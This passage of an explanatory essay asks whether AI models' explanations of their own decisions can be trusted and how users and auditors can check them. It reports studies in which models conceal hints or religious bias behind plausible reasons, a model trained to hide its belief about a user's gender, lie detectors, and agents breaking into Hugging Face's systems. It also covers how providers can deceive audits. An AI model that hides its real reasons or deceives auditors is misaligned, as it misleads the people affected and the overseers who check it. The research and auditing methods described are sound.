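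An explainer that correctly predicts its own behavior may still be unable to tell a user its reasons. The bouncer could predict that he would refuse a certain man by picturing the man at the door, without knowing which feature made him say no. Lindsey also describes a test by Laine and colleagues that comes closer to measuring whether models know their reasons. Models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, and did barely better than chance.

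In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment on language models similar to the one about homes and films. They trained two OpenAI models to choose things such as flats or holidays, using a random weight for each attribute. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy. Further training in reporting made them more accurate, even about decisions the researchers hadn't trained them to make.

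Because the weights were random, a model couldn't have worked them out from common ideas about what people want in a flat. A correct report of them is therefore better evidence about the model's reasons than self-prediction is. But the report might still not come from observing the decision, since training could have taught the model both to choose by a certain weight and to state it.

**Noticing a planted thought.** In his own experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey added a pattern of activity representing some concept to the model's internal state, then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The models sometimes named the right concept, but missed it most of the time. The correct reports at least meet Šekrst's causation condition, because the planted state helped produce them.

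Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a choice blindness test. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it had not. But if he had also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. So the model's answer about its intent depended partly on its earlier internal state, and changing that state could make it confabulate.

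These experiments suggest that a language model's account of its reasons can give some information about them, but not reliably. They don't establish that the model behind a given chatbot knows why it gave a particular answer. A user who catches a chatbot giving a false reason therefore has weaker grounds for suspecting a lie than he would with the bouncer.

### Signs that the explainer knew

Suppose the guest has established that the bouncer didn't turn him away because of his shoes. He can't learn from more contradictions whether the bouncer knew that, so he has to look for other signs.

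He might first check whether the bouncer's false reasons all make the bouncer look fair. This wouldn't reliably separate lies from innocent mistakes, because confabulated reasons are usually respectable too. People draw them from common ideas about why a decent person would act that way. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants insisted that the others hadn't influenced them, which was flattering but wrong. People who only heard the experiments described made the same mistake about strangers, whom they had no reason to flatter.

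False reasons that favour the speaker are weak evidence of lying, because confabulators often give them too. If, to use invented figures, 90 percent of liars' false reasons and 80 percent of confabulators' favour the speaker, each such reason multiplies the odds of a lie by only 1.125. Ten of them, treated as independent, would move the odds from 1:1 to about 3:1. False reasons that *hurt* the speaker are more informative. A bouncer who keeps giving false reasons that could get him fired is probably not lying to protect himself.

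A reason that changes with the audience or the stakes is better evidence of lying. If the bouncer tells the guest "shoes" and tells a colleague "you know what the manager wants", he probably knew the real reason all along. A confabulator should give everyone the same reason, though he may think harder when his boss asks than when a stranger does, or a different question may bring a different plausible cause to mind. A disciplined liar also tells everyone the same thing. This sign is weaker with chatbots, because a model that tends to agree with users may give each of them a different reason without concealing anything. The guest will also rarely hear what the bouncer says to his colleagues.

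The guest could also show the bouncer evidence, such as a list of twenty men in white shoes that notes who got in, but the bouncer's reaction may not reveal whether he is lying or confabulating. Johansson's participants were confabulating and reacted with surprise, which a liar can fake. The shoppers with the stockings were confabulating too, yet they flatly denied that position had influenced them, as a liar might.

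An admission isn't reliable either. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs unprompted, but when the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. For some words, the number who agreed was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced. A bouncer who says "I suppose it must have been his skin" may be adopting the guest's theory just as he adopted the one about shoes.

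The bouncer's later behavior may tell the guest more. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who learned of such an influence would try to correct for it, so a bouncer who sincerely wanted to be fair should start letting in more dark-skinned men in white shoes. A bouncer who only finds a better excuse looks more like a liar. This is still weak evidence, because unease doesn't disappear when someone points it out, and a liar who has just been caught has good reason to behave well for a while.

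Showing the explainer the evidence also makes it harder for him to claim later that he believed a false explanation, even if the user can't read his reaction. Suppose an applicant sends a lender proof that "insufficient income" can't have been the reason for its refusal, and the lender's staff read the proof and accept it. If they then give the same reason to the next applicant in the same position, they can't claim to have believed it, so the lender's easiest defence is to say that nobody read the proof.

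## Can a language model's account of its reasons be checked from outside?

A language model is much easier to test than a person, even for a user who can't see how it works. The user can put the same case to it many times, changing one detail each time, and open a new conversation for each version so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. A person would lose patience with so many similar questions.

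Suppose he pastes in a loan application and asks the chatbot to approve or refuse it. The applicant spends 43 percent of her income on debt payments. The chatbot refuses and says that her debts are too high. The user can check this in two steps:

1. He lowers the debts, leaves everything else alone, and submits the application in a new conversation. If the chatbot now approves it, the debts did matter.
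2. He restores the debts and changes something the explanation left out, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. If the chatbot approves this version, religion mattered too.

The user needs new conversations because, in the old one, the chatbot could make its next answer match its earlier explanation. If each change leads to approval, the explanation was true but incomplete. An example is a bouncer who blames a guest's white shoes but refuses white shoes only on dark-skinned guests.

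A first step that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka ran this step thousands of times on simpler decisions in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025). A model judged whether a short text was positive or negative, then named the word that mattered most, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". The researchers blacked out that word and asked again in a separate session. In one set of 1,000 texts, this changed a model's verdict only 13 percent of the time.

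The researchers also identified the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its verdict. Blacking out even that word changed the verdict only 30 percent of the time. Often no single word was decisive, so an explanation can fail this test without being false. Likewise, the loan applicant may also have a short credit history, and either problem alone may have been enough to refuse her. The user can test this by fixing both.

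Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. If one approves a certain application 60 percent of the time, two identical copies of that application will get different decisions 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The user therefore has to submit each version several times before he can attribute a different decision to the change he made.

### Planting the reason

The user has to guess which unmentioned feature to change in the second step. Researchers can avoid guessing by supplying the operative reason themselves.

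In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with additions meant to push them towards one answer. Some prompts included a remark that the user thought the answer was, say, (B), but was curious to hear the model's view. Others included a series of example questions whose correct answer was always (A). These additions often changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

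Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers added hints to questions and checked whether the working mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites disclosure rates as low as 25 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

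Newer models vary in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and counted 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, with individual scores from 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1, which was also in Anthropic's experiment, scored 74.8 percent, so some of the apparent improvement may come from differences in how the researchers ran and scored the tests. Under a second scoring method, the average was 82.6 percent and two OLMo models swapped places in the ranking.

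*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) suggests that models are less likely to disclose the reasons that look worst. The researchers inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models seldom disclosed them when asked. They disclosed extreme insertions less often than plausible ones. Qwen3-235B, for example, disclosed extreme insertions only 17.9 percent of the time.

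Leaving out a hint isn't always unfaithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. Suppose a hint points to (B), so the model considers (B) first, finds a sound argument for it and stops. Its stated reasoning then accurately describes how it reached the answer but omits why it considered (B) first. This defence helps the loan applicant less, because she wants to know whether she would have got the loan if she belonged to another religion.

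Hint tests also stop being useful when models no longer follow the hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company admits it has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need hints. If an explanation is faithful, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property researchers call simulatability.

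The researchers took cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and traffic dilemmas. A model answered a question about one case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then predicted how the first would answer a similar case, which usually differed in only one or two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers then gave the similar case to the first model to see which predictions were right.

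They express the benefit as the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations corrected 9 of its 30 mistakes, so the NSG is 9/30, or 30 percent. An NSG of 100 percent means the explanations made every prediction correct, zero means they didn't help, and a negative NSG means they made the predictions less accurate.

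The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent and a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average NSG was 42.8 percent for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for the traffic dilemmas.

Randomness explains some of the remaining errors, because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of at most 77.8 percent. Its explanations achieved 35.6 percent, so they still left out a lot.

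An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whether or not it describes how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for both kinds of explanation and how much of the benefit remained after the replacement.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, outsider's explanation | Outsider's share of the benefit |
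| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge, but the advantage was small. A user who reads a model's explanation therefore mostly learns what any capable model would have said to defend the same answer. Nisbett and Bellows found something similar when outsiders guessed what had influenced people's ratings, though here the models did slightly better than outsiders at explaining their own answers.

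For each model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle, and the men died again.

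### A good average and one hidden reason

An explanation can score well on this test and still hide the reason that matters most to the user. Suppose a lender reviews 1,000 similar loan applications, refusing everyone with high debts and also 37 people with low debts because of their religion. Without an explanation, a predictor gets 700 decisions right. Given the explanation that the lender decides by debts alone, it gets 963 right. The NSG is 263/300, or 88 percent, far higher than any model's average in the experiment. The 37 decisions the predictor still gets wrong are the refusals based on religion.

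Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also looked for signs that models were hiding social bias. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. They conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing complicated judgements. This is reassuring about those tasks, but the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons in them.

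In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden reasons using only black-box access. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. The system then writes two versions of each application that differ in one of these features, and records the tested model's decisions. A feature has an effect if changing it flips decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other. The researchers count the feature as unmentioned if the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the flipped cases.

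In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the refusal, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. In the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason in either explanation. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

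That one pair isn't conclusive. If the researchers used the standard form of their test, the published significance level implies that the decision flipped in about 350 of the 2,500 pairs, with roughly 220 flips favouring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. A user who saw a single flip would therefore have little idea whether religion or chance had caused it. He would need about 800 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of this size.

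The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In all seven, they found effects that the models' explanations did not mention, typically of two to six percentage points. The gender effects favoured women and the racial ones favoured minorities. About a third of the effects had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero, so some of them may not be real. But when the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 tests, the method caught 34 of the biases.

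The system is easier to fool in another way, because it counts dismissing a factor as disclosing it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it, for example as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This counts as disclosure even if the background did affect the decision.

Freedman and Toni's formula for predicting models' choices agreed with the models' stated reasons only 61 percent of the time. To test which was right when the two disagreed, they took 314 such cases and deleted either the attribute the model had named as most important or the one the formula had identified. Deleting the model's attribute changed its choice 36 percent of the time, and deleting the formula's changed it 59 percent of the time. This suggests that the stated reasons often mattered, but that other reasons usually mattered more.

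In a fresh context, the models also scored how decisive each attribute was. The top-scoring attribute stayed the same across rewordings and repeats more often than the one the models named directly (69 percent versus 62 percent), but it was no more likely to match the most decisive attribute in the formula.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the lie

Asking a model whether it has lied is not much use. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?", and it never admitted lying. They tried asking about other things instead. They define a lie as a wrong answer to a question the model normally gets right, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a model can intend to deceive.

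In "How to Catch an AI Liar", researchers asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. Some had no right answer, like a request to choose randomly between yes and no. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation that ended just after the suspected lie, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. They then used a formula, fitted to GPT-3.5's answers after lies and after true statements, to convert the 48 answers into a probability that the model had lied.

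The researchers measured success by how often the detector rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing would score 50 percent. The detector scored nearly 100 percent on new lies of the kind it was fitted to. It scored 76 percent on lies that a model told to achieve a goal, such as when it played a pet seller trying to get rid of unhealthy dogs. On wrong answers caused by the kind of user suggestions Turpin tested, it scored 42 percent, worse than guessing. A version that used the model's exact probabilities of saying yes or no raised this to 74 percent, but the detector did worse when the conversation included the model's explanation of its answer.

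The detector seems to respond to a model's readiness to keep lying rather than to the lie itself. It can raise a false alarm if the model has been told to lie but hasn't yet, and it can miss a lie if the model has since been told to be truthful. It is therefore unlikely to be much help to a user who suspects one false reason in an otherwise honest conversation.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried the method on models they had trained to conceal something. They checked that the models were really lying, since a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it. One model learned to treat the user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. It used the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but said it had no information when asked whether the user was male or female.

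When the researchers told models to lie about trivia, asking unrelated questions had distinguished lies from honest answers with 85 percent accuracy, giving both equal weight. On the trained models, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. It was also close to guessing when the researchers only instructed a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, so training can't fully explain the low accuracy.

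The best detector, another language model that read the working, scored 82 percent. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the working to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs. A user who sees only the final answer couldn't use this detector, but could ask for the French translation, which revealed what the direct question didn't.

### Training a model to report its reasons

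Developers can also train models on these tests. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added words or phrases to questions and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning an addition that had changed its answer, and for leaving out one that hadn't. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says he did it to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" makes the model say that Jordan wanted the credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

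Before training, whether a model mentioned an addition was almost unrelated to whether the addition had influenced it. After training, the correlation reached 0.66 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.69 on an unfamiliar set. The researchers found no sign that the two small models they trained earned rewards just by copying the question.

In a separate experiment, models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but still tended to leave the addition out when they explained their answers. A user who suspects that a particular feature influenced an answer may therefore learn more by asking about it directly as well as requesting an explanation.

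Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to make their explanations and behaviour agree by changing either one. They asked a model for a rule describing when it refuses requests and checked the rule against its responses. Training the model to give rules that fit its responses raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36 to 92 percent. Training it to follow its rules cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0 to 0.5 percent.

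Other researchers have had some success with related methods. After Doi and colleagues trained a model on examples that named the most influential word, the words it chose passed their blackout test 25.5 percent of the time, up from 14.0 percent. Mayne and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on training models for honesty through "confessions" as evidence that models can learn to report internal information more accurately.

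Self-CTrL trains explanations to fit behaviour, which should make them describe the model more accurately. It also trains behaviour to fit explanations, which can make a stated reason harder to contradict without making it true of earlier decisions. Suppose a bouncer turns away a guest for being dark-skinned but says the club bans white shoes. If he is then made to enforce that ban on everyone, his claim about the club becomes true and dark-skinned guests are better off, but it is still false that he refused the first guest because of his shoes.

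Even in the first direction, training rewards explanations that predict behaviour, so an explanation could name white shoes instead of skin colour if the two always went together. Leaving out a hidden reason that rarely changes the outcome also loses little reward. With the 1,000 loan applications, a lender that mentioned only debts would be consistent in 96 percent of cases, so the training would put little pressure on it to mention religion.

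The best evidence that such training can produce true reports is another experiment by Pres and colleagues. They taught a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They then taught it to state the true chances for 50 of the coins, and rewarded it for stating chances that matched its own simulated flips for another 40. They left the last ten out of both kinds of training. After training, the chances it stated for those ten matched its own flips much better than before. They were also almost as close to the true chances as the statements of a model that had been taught the true chances of the other 90 directly. The researchers knew the true chances independently, so they could check the model's statements against more than its own flips, but the experiment gave the model no incentive to hide a coin's bias.

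Cheah and colleagues found that training a model to disclose one kind of influence doesn't easily lead it to disclose another. Training on random insertions made one of their two models somewhat more open about being swayed by a user's opinion, but not the other. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model disclose random insertions. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a familiar test even though it still doesn't disclose other influences. Auditors should include some changes in their tests that the developer hasn't trained the model on.

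### Tests for an ordinary user

Anyone with a chatbot can run the loan test. The user should turn off any memory of past conversations and decide in advance which detail to change. Ten runs of each version are enough to reveal a large effect, such as nine approvals against one. They are too few to interpret a result like seven against five, because a chatbot that approves each version 60 percent of the time will produce a gap of at least two in about half of such tests. If the user tries twenty details, one may well seem to matter by chance, so he should repeat any surprising result with new applications.

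The user can also try a rough version of the prediction test. He reads the explanation, writes down what he expects the chatbot to decide in ten altered cases, and then gives it those cases. A friend who has seen the original decision but not the explanation makes predictions too. If the friend does just as well, the explanation did not help the user predict those cases.

Most people can't use the test that relies on unrelated questions, because someone must first collect known lies and honest answers to fit the formula. Detecting a preference as small as 3.7 percentage points takes hundreds of paired applications, but a consumer group could generate and submit them with a short program.

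None of this helps an applicant whose bank won't let her resubmit her application with a different religion. She could paste the application into a public chatbot, but that would test only the public chatbot. Even if the bank uses the same model, the bank may have given it different instructions.

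## What stops an explainer from fitting its story to the questioner?

Suppose a bank lets an applicant resubmit her application with a different religion. The result tells her something only if the bank treats her test like a real application, and a bank that can recognise tests can answer them differently. Cross-checking works best on a committed explainer, one who settles on a rule before the questions arrive and can't change it afterwards. Otherwise, the explainer can hear each question first and then choose a rule to suit it.

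The user can't see whether an explainer has committed. He needs some arrangement that forces it to, or that makes adjusting the story risky.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

Detectives question two suspects separately so that neither can hear the other's answers. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) formalized this idea in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. In their model, two provers try to convince a questioner that a claim is true. They may lie, they have unlimited computing power, and they can agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions start.

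A small example shows why this constrains them. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so colouring them on a map without matching neighbours takes four colours. Suppose two suspects claim to have coloured the map this way with only three. A detective who asks one suspect about one border learns nothing, because the suspect can name any two different colours. So he asks the first suspect for the colours on both sides of a randomly chosen border, and asks the second for the colour of just one of those two countries.

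The second suspect hears only the name of a country, so his answer can't depend on which border the detective asked about. His answers therefore amount to a fixed map with one colour per country, whatever the two suspects agreed. With only three colours, that map must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. If the detective asks about that border, the first suspect has to name the same colour twice or contradict his partner about one of the countries. There are six borders, so the detective has at least a 1 in 12 chance of catching them each time. Over 53 repetitions, the chance of catching them at least once is at least 99 percent.

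Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two separated provers can convince a questioner of any claim in a very large class, roughly those with a written proof that is quick to check, while revealing nothing except that the claim is true. Earlier methods for a single prover had to assume that certain problems are hard for computers. Here the questioner has to make sure that the provers can't talk to each other. (Provers who share entangled quantum particles can beat some of these methods without talking, but bouncers can't.)

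The suspects with the map fail because no correct three-colour map exists. A bouncer and his manager who agree to blame white shoes have a much better chance of getting away with it, because a club could easily ban white shoes. Separating the two only stops them from changing their story to suit the questions.

A user can question a chatbot the way police question suspects separately, by opening two new conversations with the same model. The two copies share everything they learned in training, much as suspects share a plan, but neither sees what the user asks the other. The user can ask one copy for the rule behind ten decisions and ask the other about just one of them.

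The provider runs both conversations, though, so the user has to trust it to keep them apart, unless he runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Honest copies will also sometimes disagree by chance, so he first needs to know how often the same question gets different answers. If the copies agree, that isn't independent confirmation, because a capable model may reason its way to the same excuse twice without planning to.

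### Questions the provider can't single out

An auditor who faces a single provider can hide which of his questions count. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a way to do this when the auditor wants to know whether a model accepts two groups at similar rates:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases.
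2. The provider decides every case and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short code computed from the table, which reveals no answers but lets him check later that the table hasn't changed.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves their answers without the provider learning which ones he took.
4. He calculates the gap between the two groups. Among his cases are a few check cases, whose true answers he already knows, perhaps from using the provider's public service. If one of those answers is wrong, the provider has manipulated the audit.

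The third step uses private information retrieval. Roughly, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the table entry he wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table by this list, which it cannot read, and sends back a result that only the auditor can decrypt. It is as if the club wrote down what it would do with thousands of imaginary guests, and the auditor read half the entries without the club learning which half.

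Retrieving an answer is fast. It took 1.09 milliseconds with a 128 KiB table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds with an 8 GiB table. At the faster rate, an auditor could collect 1,389 answers, the number in one of the researchers' examples, in about a second and a half. These times exclude preparation, and the provider also has to decide every case in the agreed set.

That example uses COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, and a model whose predictions differ between racial groups by 16.4 percentage points. Suppose the provider wants to hide half of this gap. If it knows which 1,389 cases the auditor will use, it has to falsify 39 answers. If it knows only that they come from a set of 2,778, the researchers calculate that it has to falsify 156. With 50 check cases, the auditor's chance of catching the provider rises from 67.9 to 90.0 percent.

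These percentages come from a formula, and the 156 is cautious because the theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, not necessarily the smallest. A rough estimate based on ordinary sampling error suggests that about 95 false answers would get the provider through four times out of five, and the chance of catching it would then be about 75 percent. The method also helps little with small gaps that affect small groups. In a dataset of social media posts with a gap of 0.8 percentage points, where the smaller group made up 8 percent of the cases, hiding the auditor's choice raised the chance of detection only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, even with 50 check cases.

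The provider still knows every case in the agreed set, so it could behave well on those cases and badly on all others. Godinot and colleagues therefore want the set to be large and representative of the people the system serves. A stronger version would encrypt the cases, so that the provider would decide them without being able to read them, but this takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

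The protocol also tests only decisions. In principle, the provider could store an explanation next to each decision, and the auditor could retrieve both. The provider would then have to write every explanation before knowing which ones anyone would compare, as a committed explainer does. The table would be much larger, and nobody seems to have measured the added overhead.

### Facts the provider doesn't know about

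The check cases work because the auditor already knows some of the true answers. He can also use such knowledge without cryptography, as long as he keeps it to himself. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proves that a provider that knows what the auditor knows can always appear both fair and honest. In the proof, the auditor accepts any answers that look fair and are close enough to what he expects. Such answers must exist, or no provider could pass, and a provider that knows his expectations can find them. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is therefore easy to deceive.

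An auditor does better if he secretly holds a set of cases with correct answers and becomes suspicious when the provider gets too many of them wrong. But honest models make mistakes too. In tests on census records and photographs of celebrities, they got about 10 to 20 percent of the auditor's cases wrong. He had to tolerate that many errors, and a dishonest provider could hide some unfairness among them.

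A bigger audit does not always solve this. The researchers tried audits of 100 to 5,000 cases in four settings. As the audits grew, the unfairness that a provider could hide shrank towards zero in only one setting, where the model judged whether the person in a photograph was smiling. That task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can be strict. Loan repayment is harder to predict, so a lender could probably hide more unfairness.

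The auditor's own answers can also keep him from detecting falsification. If they show no gap between the groups, a provider that falsifies its answers to look fairer will tend to bring them closer to the auditor's. Under the paper's model, the auditor then has no chance of catching it.

Another option is to check the platform's answers against a second source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues matched the two by guessing people's gender from their names. They suggest using what ordinary users see as the second source, since a platform may give auditors a separate interface. But the auditor has to know how often the guesses are wrong. If they are wrong 5.8 percent of the time, he should expect about seven mismatches in 127 checks from an honest platform, and 40 would be strong evidence that the platform is lying. If the platform has persuaded him that the guesses are wrong a third of the time,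 he would expect about 40 mismatches even from an honest platform.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform with this influence can escape detection no matter how many checks the auditor makes. They conclude that the auditor must estimate the error rate only from outside sources, such as a census. They also want the law to guarantee auditors access to the public version of a service. That access helps only if the platform treats auditors who use it like any other user.

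### A sealed model

A provider, such as a bank, could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which is a short string computed from the model. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the bank can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used in it. Each customer receives a decision, an explanation, and a proof that the bank computed the explanation from the sealed model by an agreed method. Her computer can check the proof without seeing the model.

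The explanation comes from a popular method called LIME. It generates a few hundred imaginary applicants who resemble the customer and runs the model on each one. It then looks for the weighted sum of features that best reproduces the model's decisions, and reports the features with the largest weights. The result depends partly on which applicants LIME generates, so a bank might want to choose them. In ExpProof, the bank commits to a random number, the customer sends another, and the two numbers determine the applicants, so neither side can choose them.

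For small neural networks, the bank took up to about a minute and a half to produce a proof of at most 13 KB, which the customer could check in about 0.12 seconds. The researchers also tried a variant for customers far from the borderline between approval and refusal. If all the imaginary applicants get the same decision, the explanation is empty, so the variant first looks for a nearby applicant who would get the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its proof took 4.85 minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check.

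The networks had two layers of 16 units each, which makes them millions of times smaller than a large language model. That difference in size is one obstacle to using the method on a chatbot that explains itself. Another is that a proof could show that the sealed model wrote "I refused you because of your debts", but the sentence could still be false.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own system. A developer can build a model that makes biased decisions but produces innocent explanations, then seal it and follow every step correctly. The customer would receive a valid proof of a misleading explanation. They suggest adding a proof of how the developer trained the model. Other researchers have worked on such proofs. LIME also only approximates the model, so even an honest bank's explanation may leave out something that mattered.

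Even if the explanations aren't useful, the commitment stops a bank from switching to a fairer model when it suspects a test, because the bank has to prove that each decision came from the sealed model. The applicant can submit two applications that differ only in religion. A model that uses religion will sometimes decide such a pair differently, however well the developer disguised the explanations, so the numbers of pairs worked out earlier for an explainer that doesn't adapt apply again. The proof can't cover a clerk who reads the model's decision and overrules it.

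### An inspector who can look inside

Someone could also examine the model directly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this helps. They trained small neural networks as auditors and gave them increasing access to the model under audit, starting with only its decision, then the raw score behind it, and finally the activity in its internal layers.

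In one task, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one case as its response to another. The researchers picked substitutes that reversed the decision but left the model about equally confident. They scored the auditors the same way Pacchiardi and colleagues scored their lie detector, so guessing would score 50 percent. Auditors that saw only the decision scored about 50 percent, however much data or computing power they had. On average, also seeing the raw score added 8 percentage points, seeing the layer nearest the output added another 6, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 5, bringing the score to about 69 percent.

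These auditors had to judge each response by itself, so the result doesn't mean decisions are useless to someone who can compare them. In another task, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups, and seeing inside the model made little difference. They did better mainly when they could ask more questions and had more computing power.

The third task was to spot lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor that saw one internal layer and trained on 100 examples scored 92 percent, while one that saw no internal layers scored only 90 percent even with 3,000 examples. Auditors with full access and all the data averaged 99 percent on the kind of lie they had trained on, which a model told because it was instructed to. They averaged 67 percent on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew an answer, and on one of these kinds they did no better than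 guessing for two of the models. More access sometimes made auditors worse at spotting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned the details of the familiar ones too closely.

Although an inspector can't simply use a lie detector, he can look for objectives hidden in the model. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found an objective that its developers had hidden in it. A second team, which could only send the model questions, didn't find it. An inspector with the first team's access might notice that a bank had trained its model to produce innocent explanations, which ExpProof can't detect.

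The user then depends on the inspector's honesty and skill, and on what the company lets the inspector see. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Investigators can still learn a good deal under such terms, but a reader of the report can't tell what OpenAI removed.

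An inspector's findings also apply only to the model he examined, which the bank may replace after he leaves. If the bank has sealed a model in a commitment and the inspector confirms that it is the one he examined, later customers can check that their own decisions came from it. They still have to trust the inspector, but they no longer have to trust the bank to keep using the same model.

The table lists what each safeguard asks the user to trust in place of the explainer, and how a false explanation could survive it.

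| Safeguard | What the user must trust instead | How a false explanation can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate questioning | That the suspects, or the copies of a model, can't communicate | They share a false story that never contradicts itself |
| Questions the provider can't single out | The encryption, and the auditor's choice of cases | The provider behaves differently outside the agreed set |
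| Independent knowledge | That the auditor's source is roughly right and that the provider neither knows its contents nor influenced its error rate | The false answers look like ordinary errors |
| Commitment with a proof | The cryptography, and that nobody overrules the sealed model | The developer built the model to yield innocent explanations |
| Inspector with deeper access | The inspector's honesty, skill and freedom to look | He misses it, or the company changes the model after he leaves |
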